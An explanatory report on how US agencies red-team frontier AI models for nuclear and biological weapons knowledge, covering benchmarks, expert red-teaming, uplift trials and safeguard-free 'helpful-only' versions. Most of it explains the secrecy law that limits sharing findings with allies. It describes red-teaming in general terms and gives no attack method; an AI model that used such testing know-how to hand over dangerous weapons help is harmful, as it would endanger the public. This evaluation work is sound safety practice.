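# Classified testing of frontier AI models for nuclear and biological risk, and what allied governments can be told

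## Security classification, clearances and model testing explained

A classified evaluation of an AI model is a test that uses secret material, runs on a secret computer system or produces secret findings. US agencies have run such tests for nuclear risk since 2024 and have planned similar ones for biological risk. They test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Several allied governments have public AI institutes that test advanced models, often the same ones. Secrecy rules written for other kinds of information mainly determine what US agencies may tell these institutes.

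Suppose a US agency loads a new model onto a classified system, where nuclear weapons specialists question it for some weeks and conclude that it gives dangerous help. The developer is about to release the model worldwide. An allied AI institute, which is also testing the model and has found nothing alarming, asks the agency what the specialists saw. The agency may want to answer but lack the authority to do so, and the official who asked may not be authorized to hear the answer.

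Axios reported in November 2024, in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had been red-teaming a model from the US developer Anthropic in a top secret environment. In red-teaming, experts act as hostile users and try to get dangerous help from a model. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders do not know whether they were reassuring.

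NNSA, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, employs people who can judge whether a model's answers about those weapons are right. CAISI, the US AI institute, is part of the Commerce Department and tests models before their release. It was renamed CAISSI in 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI is part of Britain's science and technology ministry and, like CAISI, has testing agreements with several developers.

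### How testers look for dangerous capabilities

Testers evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities try to establish how much it could help a user who wants to cause serious harm. The cheapest method is a benchmark, in which software puts a few hundred questions to the model and compares its replies with reference answers. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, in FedScoop, describes one such benchmark, DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly; the best answered about two-thirds.

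Test designers often put the same questions to people to give a model's score a point of comparison. On a virology test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, human experts averaged 22%, and Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 scored 59%. Such scores are good evidence that a model knows a great deal, but much weaker evidence that it could help a malicious beginner complete months of practical work. The tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic wrote in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies a model's release) that the automated tests for its higher danger level were "largely saturated". The model scored so well that the tests could no longer rule out the danger, although a high score did not establish it either.

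Expert red-teaming comes closer to the situation that worries governments, because a specialist can follow up an answer, notice an error and press for the missing step. Its results depend heavily on the specialist. In September 2026, Anthropic asked experts to rate Claude Mythos 5.1's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. A foreign institute that received only the overall verdict would not learn of that disagreement.

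The third method is the human uplift study, which measures uplift, or how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than without it. In one trial for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic divided twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology into a group that could use the model and a group that had only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write a detailed plan for a novel piece of laboratory work. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

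Such trials are slow and expensive, and small differences in their design can change the result. In a second trial, experts wrote a laboratory protocol and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures and people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, which would suggest that the newer model is weaker. But the Opus 4.5 groups had four days for the task and the Opus 4.6 groups had three. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for concern from fewer than 4.5 failures to fewer than 1.8, because it said the stricter figure better reflected the obstacles of real laboratory work. "Below the threshold" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which threshold and which trial. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran no such trial, only automated tests, because it judged that the model did not exceed the capabilities of one it had already tested.

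Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so whichever method testers choose, refusals lower scores without showing what the model can do. Developers therefore prepare a version with the safeguards removed, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only", and give outside evaluators the protected version, the unprotected one or both. The unprotected version shows what a hostile user could get by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model, although Anthropic found that even its helpful-only model occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks. In the invented case, if the US agency tested an unprotected model and the allied institute tested the public one, their results could differ completely and both be correct.

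### Which parts of a test can be secret

The questions and their reference answers are the most obvious parts of a test to keep secret. Scale withholds DualChem's questions because models learn from widely distributed tests, and a model that has seen the questions gets a misleadingly high score, a concern unrelated to national security. In nuclear testing, a reference answer written by a weapons specialist may itself be a weapons secret, and even a question alone can reveal which step the specialist considers decisive. For cyber testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order, told several officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, sets the threshold, and the officials are to share assessments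 with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Threat intelligence is a separate secret that is easier to overlook. To decide whom to imitate, testers want to know what hostile groups have tried, what they possess and where they have failed. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's (2024) summary of a presidential memorandum on AI, the Department of Homeland Security should supply "threat and risk information" for biological tests, and use it to judge whether proposed tests were feasible and to help interpret their results. If an informant reported that a group had given up at a certain stage, and testers then wrote twenty questions about that stage, the set would point towards the informant even if each question came from an ordinary textbook.

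Findings can also be sensitive. If an agency announced that a particular model gives accurate help with a particular problem, it would tell hostile readers which product to use and confirm that the help was accurate. That confirmation explains why agencies guard findings even from the company whose model they tested. Anthropic runs no nuclear evaluations of its own, does not publish the results of NNSA's, and receives from the agency "only high-level metrics and guidance". Findings may stay private without being classified. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns on the page for its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that publications in this area can create hazards by spreading information or drawing attention to it, and promises to publish only after expert review.

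An agency can sometimes share useful findings from classified tests without sharing the transcripts. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA, after a year of red-teaming, gave the company a list of nuclear risk indicators written at a classification level its staff could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for worrying conversations. Without the transcripts, it could not have checked for itself how well the list reflected them.

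### Levels, clearances, need to know and originator control

Classification is an official's decision that information needs protection, with a label showing how much it needs. The United States uses three levels, based on the harm officials expect from disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An agency might, for example, openly acknowledge that it tests AI models but classify a certain model's failure as Secret and the transcript showing what the model got right as Top Secret. Officials classify most American secrets as national security information under an executive order. Information about nuclear weapons falls mainly into a separate legal category, Restricted Data, which is secret by statute.

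Classification applies to information in any form. Copying one Secret sentence into an otherwise open report makes the report Secret, and rewording the sentence does not help if the meaning survives. To share a finding more widely, someone with the authority to do so therefore normally has to produce a sanitised summary, a version rewritten for a lower classification level or for the public. Computers also need approval to handle information at a given level. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, NNSA has announced its first cloud environment authorised to process secret and restricted data. Evaluators cannot run a test that contains such data on an ordinary commercial server.

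A clearance is a government's decision, usually after a background investigation, that a person may be trusted with secrets up to a stated level. A biologist with a Secret clearance may read a Secret test report but not its Top Secret annex, however relevant her expertise. Each government grants its own clearances, so a US agency can rely on a British official's clearance only where the two governments have a security agreement, a promise to protect each other's classified information.

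A clearance alone gives access to very little, because the need-to-know rule lets a cleared person see a secret only if a task requires it. An engineer who designs submarine reactors may hold a Top Secret clearance and work for the agency that tested the model, but an interest in AI does not entitle him to read the transcripts. The person who holds the information decides who needs it, and may be cautious because a mistaken disclosure can end a career, while a refusal rarely causes trouble for the holder.

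Under originator control, whoever receives a secret may not pass it on without the consent of the government or agency that produced it. If NNSA sends a finding to the British defence ministry, the ministry may not forward it to Canada's AI institute until NNSA agrees. If NNSA released the finding to the ministry alone, the ministry also needs consent to share it with UK AISI. The rule can also bind the agency that ran the test. If its questions drew on an intelligence service's report or a third country's material, the agency needs that service's or country's consent before it can release any finding that would reveal that information.

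### Why a civilian institute may hold none of it

In the invented case, the allied institute would naturally ask its American counterpart, CAISI, which may have nothing to share. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's analysis, explains that the memorandum made the US institute responsible for voluntary, unclassified testing before release. Its remit included biological, chemical and cyber risks but not nuclear risk, which went to the Energy Department. The Energy Department, which the allied institute does not normally deal with, would therefore hold the questions, intelligence and findings of a nuclear test.

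The division is less clear for biological risk. Anthropic says that CAISI and partners elsewhere in the US government red-teamed Claude Opus 4.6 for one week to test whether it could help biology experts "in a national security context". A civilian institute can evidently work with agencies that hold secrets. Anthropic described the exercise in two sentences and gave no result, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the partners' knowledge CAISI was allowed to keep.

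Classified work also poses practical problems for AI institutes, which recruit from universities and technology companies, work with outside researchers and gain much of their standing by publishing. To receive a Secret finding, an institute needs cleared staff, a secure room, approved computers and an originator willing to send it. *Safer together*, a 2024 essay by the non-profit The Future Society on the OECD's AI policy site, suggested that AI institutes could recognise one another's evaluations, so that a test in one country would count in the others without being repeated. It also named the handling of sensitive data as a significant obstacle to cooperation. For nuclear tests that obstacle seems close to decisive, since an institute can hardly vouch for a result when it cannot see the questions, the answers or the score.

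The allied institute can still run its own test if the developer gives it access to the model. It would have to write its questions without knowing where the American specialists found problems, and it would need nuclear experts to grade the answers. Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons, has such experts in its government. Canada and Australia have no weapons programme to draw on, so they would find it much harder to replace an American finding.

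## 1946 to 2024: which allies may receive US nuclear weapons data

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, governs whether the US Energy Department may tell an ally what an AI model got right about nuclear weapons. The 1946 Act transferred nuclear work from the army, which had run the wartime Manhattan Project, to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Congress kept the project's rigid controls on information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, and gave the protected information the legal name Restricted Data. The Energy Department now holds the Commission's powers over nuclear secrets, though the statute still refers to "the Commission".

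### Information that is secret from the start

The Act defines Restricted Data by subject, regardless of who produced the data or whether a document is marked as classified. The definition, at 42 U.S.C. 2014(y), covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly enriched uranium and plutonium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or removed from the category under section 142 of the Act.

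Restricted Data, unlike national security information, is secret without any official deciding to classify it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". In a 1979 court brief, which Goodale quotes in the New York Law Journal, government lawyers argued that Congress wanted to stop anyone from divulging sensitive information before the government could assess it. They concluded that even a private author's original work could be Restricted Data.

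In practice, the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides whether new nuclear information is secret, under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. Until the director decides, information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as classified. To classify it, the director must find both that it fits the definition and that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defence. The director considers, among other things, how widely known the information is, whether it would help another state or terrorists develop a weapon, and what the public would gain from publication. If there is significant doubt, the director may not classify it. Officials start by presuming that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data and that basic science is not.

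As a further safeguard for private work, if someone in the United States generates the information without a government contract, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify it. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. These rules are hard to reconcile with the idea of secrecy from birth, because a physicist's private calculation may be presumed secret as soon as she writes it down, even though only those two officials can decide whether it is.

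### The Progressive case

On 27 February 1979 The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine, sent the Energy Department an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland describing how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine's managing editor asked the department to verify its technical accuracy. Officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine declined, and on 8 March the government sued to stop publication.

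The defendants argued that the article contained only public information that any diligent reader could find. The government conceded that some of it was public, but argued that a writer who collects and combines public information can produce something properly secret. The trial judge, Warren (1979), agreed with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, relying partly on the physicist Hans Bethe, who did not believe that scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew them. Warren also gave weight to the author's skill in recognising what was relevant and asking the right questions. He doubted that the article was a "do-it yourself" guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends.

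Warren reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He granted the injunction, believing it to be the first of its kind in American history. The Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but Warren distinguished that case partly because a specific statute protected Restricted Data.

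When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he answered in a secret opinion. According to the Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*, other newspapers then published the information, the government abandoned its effort to stop publication, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979. No appeal court decided whether the constitution allows the government to suppress private work of this kind, so the strongest judicial support for that power is one trial judge's preliminary ruling.

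The Federation of American Scientists, which filed a brief in the case, warned Warren that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, could raise the same conflict. The Act's definition does not cover biology, so an agency can classify the findings of a biological test only as national security information, which requires an official's decision.

### When a model writes the text

The Energy Department's definitions do not mention AI models, but their logic covers models fairly easily. Restricted Data is defined by subject, so a model's account of weapon design falls within the definition, as Morland's did. The fact that the model learned from public text does not fully settle the question, because Warren reasoned that someone can produce a secret by selecting and combining public facts. He counted the skill this takes as part of the danger, and a model may supply that skill to a user who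 lacks it. If the model only repeats a textbook, however, the director has to consider whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would make the whole system less credible.

Deciding who generated the text is harder. The rules apply to any "person or agency" that generates potential Restricted Data, and their definition of a person includes companies and foreign governments but not software. The generator could be the user who asked, the developer who trained the model or the company that ran it. This hardly matters in an NNSA test, because information produced by or for the government is government information and trained reviewers decide how to mark it. If a member of the public obtains the same answer, it looks like privately generated information, which only the secretary or deputy secretary can classify.

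The rules define classified matter as "anything in physical or electronic form that contains or reveals classified information". Read literally, that could include the model itself if it reliably produces a weapons secret, and its developer could then hardly sell access to it. The department would have strong reasons to avoid this reading, because it would have to treat a commercial product, possibly already in use around the world, as a classified object, and doing so would reveal that the product contained something worth extracting.

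### Why officials may not confirm a correct answer

A leak does not declassify Restricted Data, although the department will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. The department therefore has a "no comment" policy for people with access to nuclear secrets. They may not confirm or expand on the technical accuracy or classification status of anything in the open literature that is, or that they suspect is, Restricted Data. According to the rules, a comment can do more damage than the publication by confirming where the secret is, that it is classified or that it is correct. The policy is much older than the current rules, and similar wording in the Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013) goes back to 1997.

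Suppose ten accounts of a device are circulating and nine are wrong. A reader without specialist knowledge cannot tell which one is right. A weapons scientist who says the seventh is about right reveals the secret, even if he adds no details. An official who denies the nine false accounts and declines to discuss the seventh reveals just as much, so both have to stay silent about all ten.

In 1979 the magazine asked for the kind of confirmation that the policy now rules out, and the lawsuit partly supplied it. In his published findings, Warren, the federal judge in the case, described the article as more accurate and detailed than anything then in the public literature, so anyone who later obtained a copy had reason to take it seriously.

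Grading a model's answers poses the same problem. A specialist's judgment of which answers are right or wrong may be secret even if the questions come from the open internet and the answers from a commercial product. A total score on undisclosed questions reveals much less, which helps explain why NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level results. The policy also means that an allied institute could not get around the secrecy rules by sending its own transcripts to an American weapons specialist and asking which answers were correct. The specialist could reply only through a channel that allowed disclosure of Restricted Data.

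### The routes in section 144

Under section 141 of the Act, US agencies may exchange Restricted Data with other nations only through the four routes in section 144.

| Route | Who shares, and with whom | What they may share | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144(a) | Energy Department, with another nation | Data on civilian reactors, nuclear materials, health and safety, and other peaceful uses | No data on the design or fabrication of weapons |
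| 144(b) | Defense Department, with another nation or a regional defence organisation | Data needed for defence plans, training, judging potential enemies' nuclear capabilities, and compatible delivery systems | The recipient contributes substantially to mutual defence |
| 144(c) | Energy Department, with another nation | Data on atomic weapons and on military reactors | The recipient contributes substantially to mutual defence; for weapons data, it has also made "substantial progress" of its own |
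| 144(d) | Energy Department, with another nation | Data for controlling fissile material and weapons, verifying a treaty, or setting international classification standards | The exchange serves the security of both countries |

Every route also requires a formal agreement for cooperation. For the military routes, the president must determine that the exchange will promote the common defence without creating an unreasonable risk to it. Once an agreement is in place, the president may authorise any US agency, not just the Energy and Defense Departments, to pass on the data that the agreement allows.

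Under 144(c), the recipient must have made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", a phrase the section does not define, and the data must be necessary to improve the recipient's own ability to design, develop or make them. This keeps weapon design data among countries that are already well on the way to a weapon, so that the United States does not help to create a new nuclear power. Neither requirement applies to data on military reactors.

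Congress added 144(c) on 2 July 1958. The same law expanded 144(b), which until then had excluded important information about the design or fabrication of a weapon's nuclear components. The United States and Britain signed the agreement that used the new power the next day.

### The Mutual Defence Agreement with Britain

The Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) describes the 1958 agreement as the most comprehensive US agreement of its kind with any country. The agreement's preamble closely follows the condition in the Act. In it, the two governments declare that both "have made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", as the UK government's text of a 2014 amendment shows. That amendment added a concern about the spread of weapons technology to states and non-state groups, which is close to the worry behind testing AI models.

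The United States and the United Kingdom signed the latest amendment to their 1958 Mutual Defense Agreement on 25 July 2024. President Biden had approved it earlier that month in the *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Amendment to the 1958 Agreement* (2024), on the joint recommendation of the secretaries of defense and energy. The main change was to remove the expiry date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment, according to *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), an analysis by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. East Carolina University's library catalogue says the amendment took effect on 14 November 2024. Axios reported NNSA's tests of Claude the same month.

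The rewritten article on information matters more for an AI finding. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024), it commits each government to share "Atomic Information" that the two jointly determine to be necessary for defence plans, training, assessing the nuclear capabilities of potential enemies, delivery systems or military reactors. Atomic Information means Restricted Data, the related category Formerly Restricted Data, and information that Britain marks ATOMIC. A separate paragraph covers weapons information that would improve the recipient's own design, development or manufacture. The governments may also share related secrets that are not nuclear, so a test report that mixes weapons data with intelligence need not be split in two.

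The amendment states, "for the avoidance of doubt", that the five purposes incorporate "support of nuclear threat reduction capabilities". It does not define that phrase or mention AI. The phrase is still the most promising basis for sharing a finding that a commercial model could help somebody build a weapon, because such a finding concerns the spread of weapons knowledge more than Britain's own arsenal.

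The agreement is between governments, and its article on information names no ministry or institute as a recipient. It is ordinarily used for military purposes. The British Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* describes it as the basis for cooperation on maintaining the British nuclear deterrent, and gives the defence secretary responsibility for the treaty. Neither government may pass the other's information to a third country or an international organisation unless the originating government has already shared the same information there itself, or has authorised the transfer and confirmed that its own law would allow it to share the information there directly. Anything "employing or derived from" exchanged information must go through both governments' reviews for sensitive material before publication. If British officials based a public warning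 about a model on an American transcript, the US government would also have to review the warning.

### ATOMAL, NATO's agreement on nuclear information

NATO members signed their first agreement on atomic information in 1955 and replaced it in 1964 with the current one, known as ATOMAL. ATOMAL is also NATO's marking for US and UK nuclear information released to the alliance. According to Overheid.nl (1965), a Dutch government collection of laws and treaties, the 1964 agreement remains in force until its parties end it unanimously or replace it.

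ATOMAL uses route 144(b), so it can reach allies that have never built a nuclear weapon. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1964), prints its four purposes in English, almost word for word as they appear in the American statute: defence plans, training, judging the capabilities of potential enemies, and delivery systems. The US government decides what information is necessary for these purposes. Recipients may use the information only for NATO defence plans and activities and for delivery systems in the alliance's common interest.

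Under the White House's *Text of Agreement Between Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Cooperation* (2013), a member state may give US atomic information only to individuals whose NATO work requires it, and may share it with another member only if the US government agrees. New NATO members do not get access automatically. President Obama sent the text to Congress in 2013 so that Croatia could receive information under it, with a formal finding that the exchange would not create an unreasonable risk. Congress then had 60 days of continuous session to consider it.

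### France, Canada and Australia

France built its own nuclear weapons, so it could presumably meet the condition of "substantial progress". But the president must also find the exchange worthwhile, and the two governments must have an agreement that covers it. *Agreement Between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation* lists France as a party to ATOMAL since 1965. In the early 1960s the US president also sent Congress a bilateral agreement with France. The accompanying message, printed in the record of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, described the agreement as part of the effort to bring modern weapons into NATO's forces. That description fits the purposes of 144(b) better than it fits the exchange of weapon designs that the US has with Britain.

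Canada has no nuclear weapons and so cannot receive design data under 144(c). However, it is a party to ATOMAL and has had its own agreement with the United States on atomic information for mutual defence since 1959. The agreement opens with the need to be prepared for atomic war and the two countries' contributions to their mutual defence (Government of Canada, 1959). This gives Canada a better starting point than many allies have for receiving information about military preparations. A report on whether a chatbot could help a terrorist group would fit the agreement less well.

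Australia is outside NATO, is not on the ATOMAL list and is not a party to the agreement between Britain and the United States. It does have a 2024 treaty with both countries on naval nuclear propulsion, which supports its plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. In the preamble, the parties recognise Australia's obligations under a separate treaty that makes the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone (UK government, 2024). The Act allows this exchange because its condition about a recipient's progress on weapons does not apply to military reactors. Australian officials may therefore learn closely guarded facts about submarine reactors, but the 2024 treaty does not entitle them to a transcript about weapons.

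### Three questions for an AI finding

Before sharing a finding from a test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge, officials must determine whether it is Restricted Data. A transcript in which a weapons specialist has marked the model's correct answers very probably is. A bare statement that the model gave worrying answers may not be, but a trained classification reviewer, not the tester, has to decide. If the finding is not Restricted Data, officials can share it under the agreements that Five Eyes and NATO governments use for other secrets.

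Moving a test finding into another category may not make it easier to share with allies. The Energy and Defense Departments can jointly move information that mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which they protect at home much like other secrets. Despite the name, the limits on sending it abroad remain, according to the Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data* definition. The Energy Department and the US director of national intelligence can also remove information about the nuclear programmes of foreign states and non-state groups from the Restricted Data category. This could make some of the intelligence behind a test easier to share, but it does not ordinarily extend to an evaluation that relied on American weapons data, and a specialist marking a model's answers would usually rely on such data.

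If the finding is Restricted Data, officials must check whether an agreement covers it, even if the country is close to Washington or the two countries' AI institutes trust each other. The British agreement clearly can cover weapon design information. ATOMAL and the Canadian agreement are narrower, and the Australian treaty concerns submarines.

The finding must also be shared for a permitted purpose, which makes even Britain's position less secure than it first appears. The British and American governments would have to determine jointly that sharing the finding was necessary, probably by treating it as nuclear threat reduction or as evidence of what a potential enemy could do. Under ATOMAL, the US government would have to connect the finding to a NATO mission. An allied official could reasonably want it to help decide whether a company should release a chatbot, but that is not one of the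 purposes in the agreement.

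## 1946 to 2024: how Five Eyes, NATO and bilateral agreements carry other secrets

US officials use an executive order to classify findings about how well an AI model answers questions about dangerous pathogens. The president can replace that order without asking Congress. No statute lists the countries that may receive these findings, and the rules for disclosing them abroad leave officials far more discretion than the Atomic Energy Act does. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) was in force when US agencies began testing frontier models on classified systems. It leaves Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data to the Act and governs almost everything else the government might want to keep secret about a model, including its skill at biology, chemistry or hacking.

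### How a biological finding becomes secret

Because biological information is not born secret, an official with written authority to classify must decide that a finding needs protection, and the order sets conditions for that decision. The information must be owned or controlled by the US government, or produced by or for it. It must also belong to one of eight categories, and the official must be able to describe the damage that could reasonably follow from disclosure. A biological test fits most easily into the category for "the development, production, or use of weapons of mass destruction". If an intelligence report helped the testers write their questions, the category for intelligence sources and methods may also apply.

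Under the condition about government ownership or control, a company that tests its own model on virology owns the result, and no official can classify it under the order merely because it is dangerous. If an agency runs the same test, or pays somebody to run it, the result is government information and an official may classify it. In the Progressive case the government went to court over a freelance writer's own work, but it relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which has no biological counterpart.

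Officials may not classify information to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, or to restrain competition, so an agency could not lawfully classify a bad test result just to protect the developer's sales. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security, or any information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. They may classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something that the separate facts do not, and this could apply to a set of biological test questions.

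A civilian tester can also produce a secret by accident. If a CAISI evaluator without classification authority found a result that seemed to need classifying, she would have to protect it and send it to an agency with the right expertise and authority, which would have 30 days to decide whether to classify it. CAISI might then be unable to publish its own result or discuss it with a foreign partner.

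The official who classifies a finding must set a date for declassifying it, normally no more than 10 years away and at most 25. The order makes exceptions for information that would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Private citizens can ask an agency to review a document sooner, but the order does not let foreign governments use that procedure with intelligence agencies. An allied institute therefore has to ask for disclosure through government-to-government channels.

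### The decision to release a secret abroad

Under the order, a US agency that receives another agency's secret may pass it to a third US agency without asking, provided that the recipients have clearances and a need to know and the originating agency has not marked it as requiring permission. To send the secret abroad, the agency needs either the originating agency's consent or a basis in a statute, in the order and its directives, or in a presidential direction. The order's definition of a foreign government includes "any element of a foreign government", so a civilian AI institute in a science ministry has the same legal standing as a defence ministry.

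For military secrets, officials then apply the National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1). *National Policy and Procedures for the Disclosure of Classified Military Information*, from the DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales to allies, describes NDP-1 as a set of criteria, limits and release arrangements run by an interagency body. According to a declassified CIA paper, the policy at the time rested on a 1958 presidential directive and a 1971 national security memorandum, and its objective was "one of national self-interest". The Defense Department gives NDP-1 only to disclosure officials who need it, so an ally cannot look up how much the United States is prepared to tell it.

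Outsiders can see how the policy works in the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), a directive that applies it within the department. Officials may share classified military information only when there is "a clearly defined benefit to the United States", and only if the disclosure meets five criteria:

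- It must fit US foreign policy towards the recipient.
- It must not create an unreasonable military risk.
- The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does.
- The United States must get back benefits at least equal to the value of what it discloses.
- Officials must limit the disclosure to what its purpose requires.

An allied AI institute could make a reasonable case under these criteria. The directive gives an exchange of information as an example of a sufficient benefit, and an institute that tests the same models has results to offer. A disclosure must also be limited to what its purpose requires, so if the institute needs to know only whether a model is dangerous, an official can justify releasing that conclusion much more easily than the transcripts.

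NDP-1 also sets a classification ceiling for each country, which varies with the type of information. An official who wants to exceed it needs an exception from the interagency National Disclosure Policy Committee or from the secretary or deputy secretary of defense. When the Defense Department briefs several countries together, it must limit the briefing to the lowest level common to all of them. The country with the lowest ceiling would therefore set the limit for a joint meeting of allied AI institutes, making it poorly suited to sharing highly classified information.

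Under the directive, officials first decide that they want to share something, and can then release it only if the recipient accepts eight conditions. Among other things, the recipient must not reveal the information, or even acknowledge having it, to a third country without written permission. It must use the information only for specified purposes, restrict access to people with clearances and an official need to know, report any leak, and let American security experts visit. General security agreements normally contain these conditions already, so the two governments do not have to negotiate them each time. Such an agreement protects whatever one government chooses to give the other, but does not oblige either of them to give anything.

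To avoid raising an ally's hopes, the directive also forbids American officials to imply a commitment, or to make a proposal that could lead to a disclosure before someone with authority has approved it. Where practical, they must remove references to documents they cannot release from those they do. An allied institute could therefore read an American report on a model without learning that a more secret one exists. Officials must record every refusal, with a summary of the reasons, in a database for American decision makers.

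However, the policy covers only information that the Defense Department originated or controls. A biological finding from the Department of Homeland Security would ordinarily fall outside it, and Homeland Security would have to decide whether to share the finding under the order and its own rules. Originator control also applies, so a finding that combined several agencies' work would need several permissions. If it included national intelligence, meaning the output of the intelligence agencies as a group, the head of the US intelligence community would have to authorise the disclosure.

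The directive also bars officials from disclosing a private firm's proprietary information without the firm's consent, unless a law authorises it. This limit could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer that gives an agency an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, will usually regard details of the model's behaviour as proprietary. Even if the agency and an ally both want to share a transcript, the agency may still need the developer's consent.

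The order's emergency exception lets an agency head disclose classified information to people not normally eligible for it if there is an imminent threat to life or the defence of the homeland requires it. This includes information that the originating agency had marked as needing its permission to share. The order does not restrict the exception to Americans. An agency could plausibly use it if it learned that an attacker was using a particular model at that moment, but it would be much harder to apply to a finding that a model might help some future attacker.

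### Release markings

Officials mark a document to show who may see it. The marking REL TO, short for "releasable to", precedes a list of countries. A Secret report marked REL TO USA, GBR may go to British officials with the right clearance and a need to know, but not to Canadians. Officials often write FVEY for all five members of the Five Eyes. NOFORN means that no foreign national may receive the information. If a document is marked neither REL TO nor NOFORN, an official has to ask before sharing it with another country.

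The person to ask is usually a foreign disclosure officer. The Marine Corps Association's *Foreign Disclosure* describes these officers as a military command's single point of contact for sharing information with foreign governments. Their training covers what they can release themselves and what they must refer to other organisations. An AI evaluator would need to consult such an officer before telling a British colleague about a result at a conference, and an officer who had never seen an AI evaluation would probably refer the question to a higher authority.

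The order requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and at what level, and officials can add release markings to each portion. One paragraph of a test report may therefore be releasable to Britain while the next is closed to all foreigners. If only a small part of a document is classified, the order directs officials to move that part into a classified addendum, or to write a version at the lowest possible classification level, whenever practicable. A test report written this way from the start would be far easier to share than one with intelligence on every page.

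### Five Eyes and the UKUSA agreement

Five Eyes governments are the likeliest recipients of American secrets, but their core agreement contains an unusually strong promise to share only signals intelligence. Britain and the United States signed it in March 1946 and, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. The two governments kept the text secret until 2010. The AP's news report on the release, *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*, quoted the 1946 pledge that each party would provide its communications intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine".

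The NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) contains a later redraft of the agreement, which representatives of the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, informally agreed in October 1956. The parties are the United States Communications Intelligence Board and the London Signal Intelligence Board. The text governs their relations "in communications intelligence matters only", which it defines as intercepting and studying foreign communications. The boards share intelligence products by default, and neither may exclude any without the other's agreement. Either may withhold a method or technique when its special interests require it, but it must notify the other and describe what it is withholding well enough to convey its significance.

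This reverses the presumption in NDP-1, under which officials need a reason to share and try not to mention what they are withholding. The promise does not cover a test of an American company's model, because such a test involves no foreign communications. If the NSA intercepted messages in which a foreign group discussed using a chatbot for biological work, GCHQ could expect to receive the intercept routinely. If another agency then tested the chatbot on the same problems, that agency would have to decide separately whether to share the results, even though they might matter more to Britain.

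The agreement also controls which parts of each government receive the intelligence. Under the 1956 text, the American board may make arrangements about communications intelligence with other British authorities only through the London board or with its approval, and British recipients need that board's approval. An AI institute in Britain's science ministry would therefore receive such material from British signals intelligence authorities, on their terms, and could not get it directly from the NSA. Each board also needs the other's consent to pass information from this source to anyone who would exploit it commercially. If a warning to an AI developer drew on an intercept, officials would have to consider whether this clause applied.

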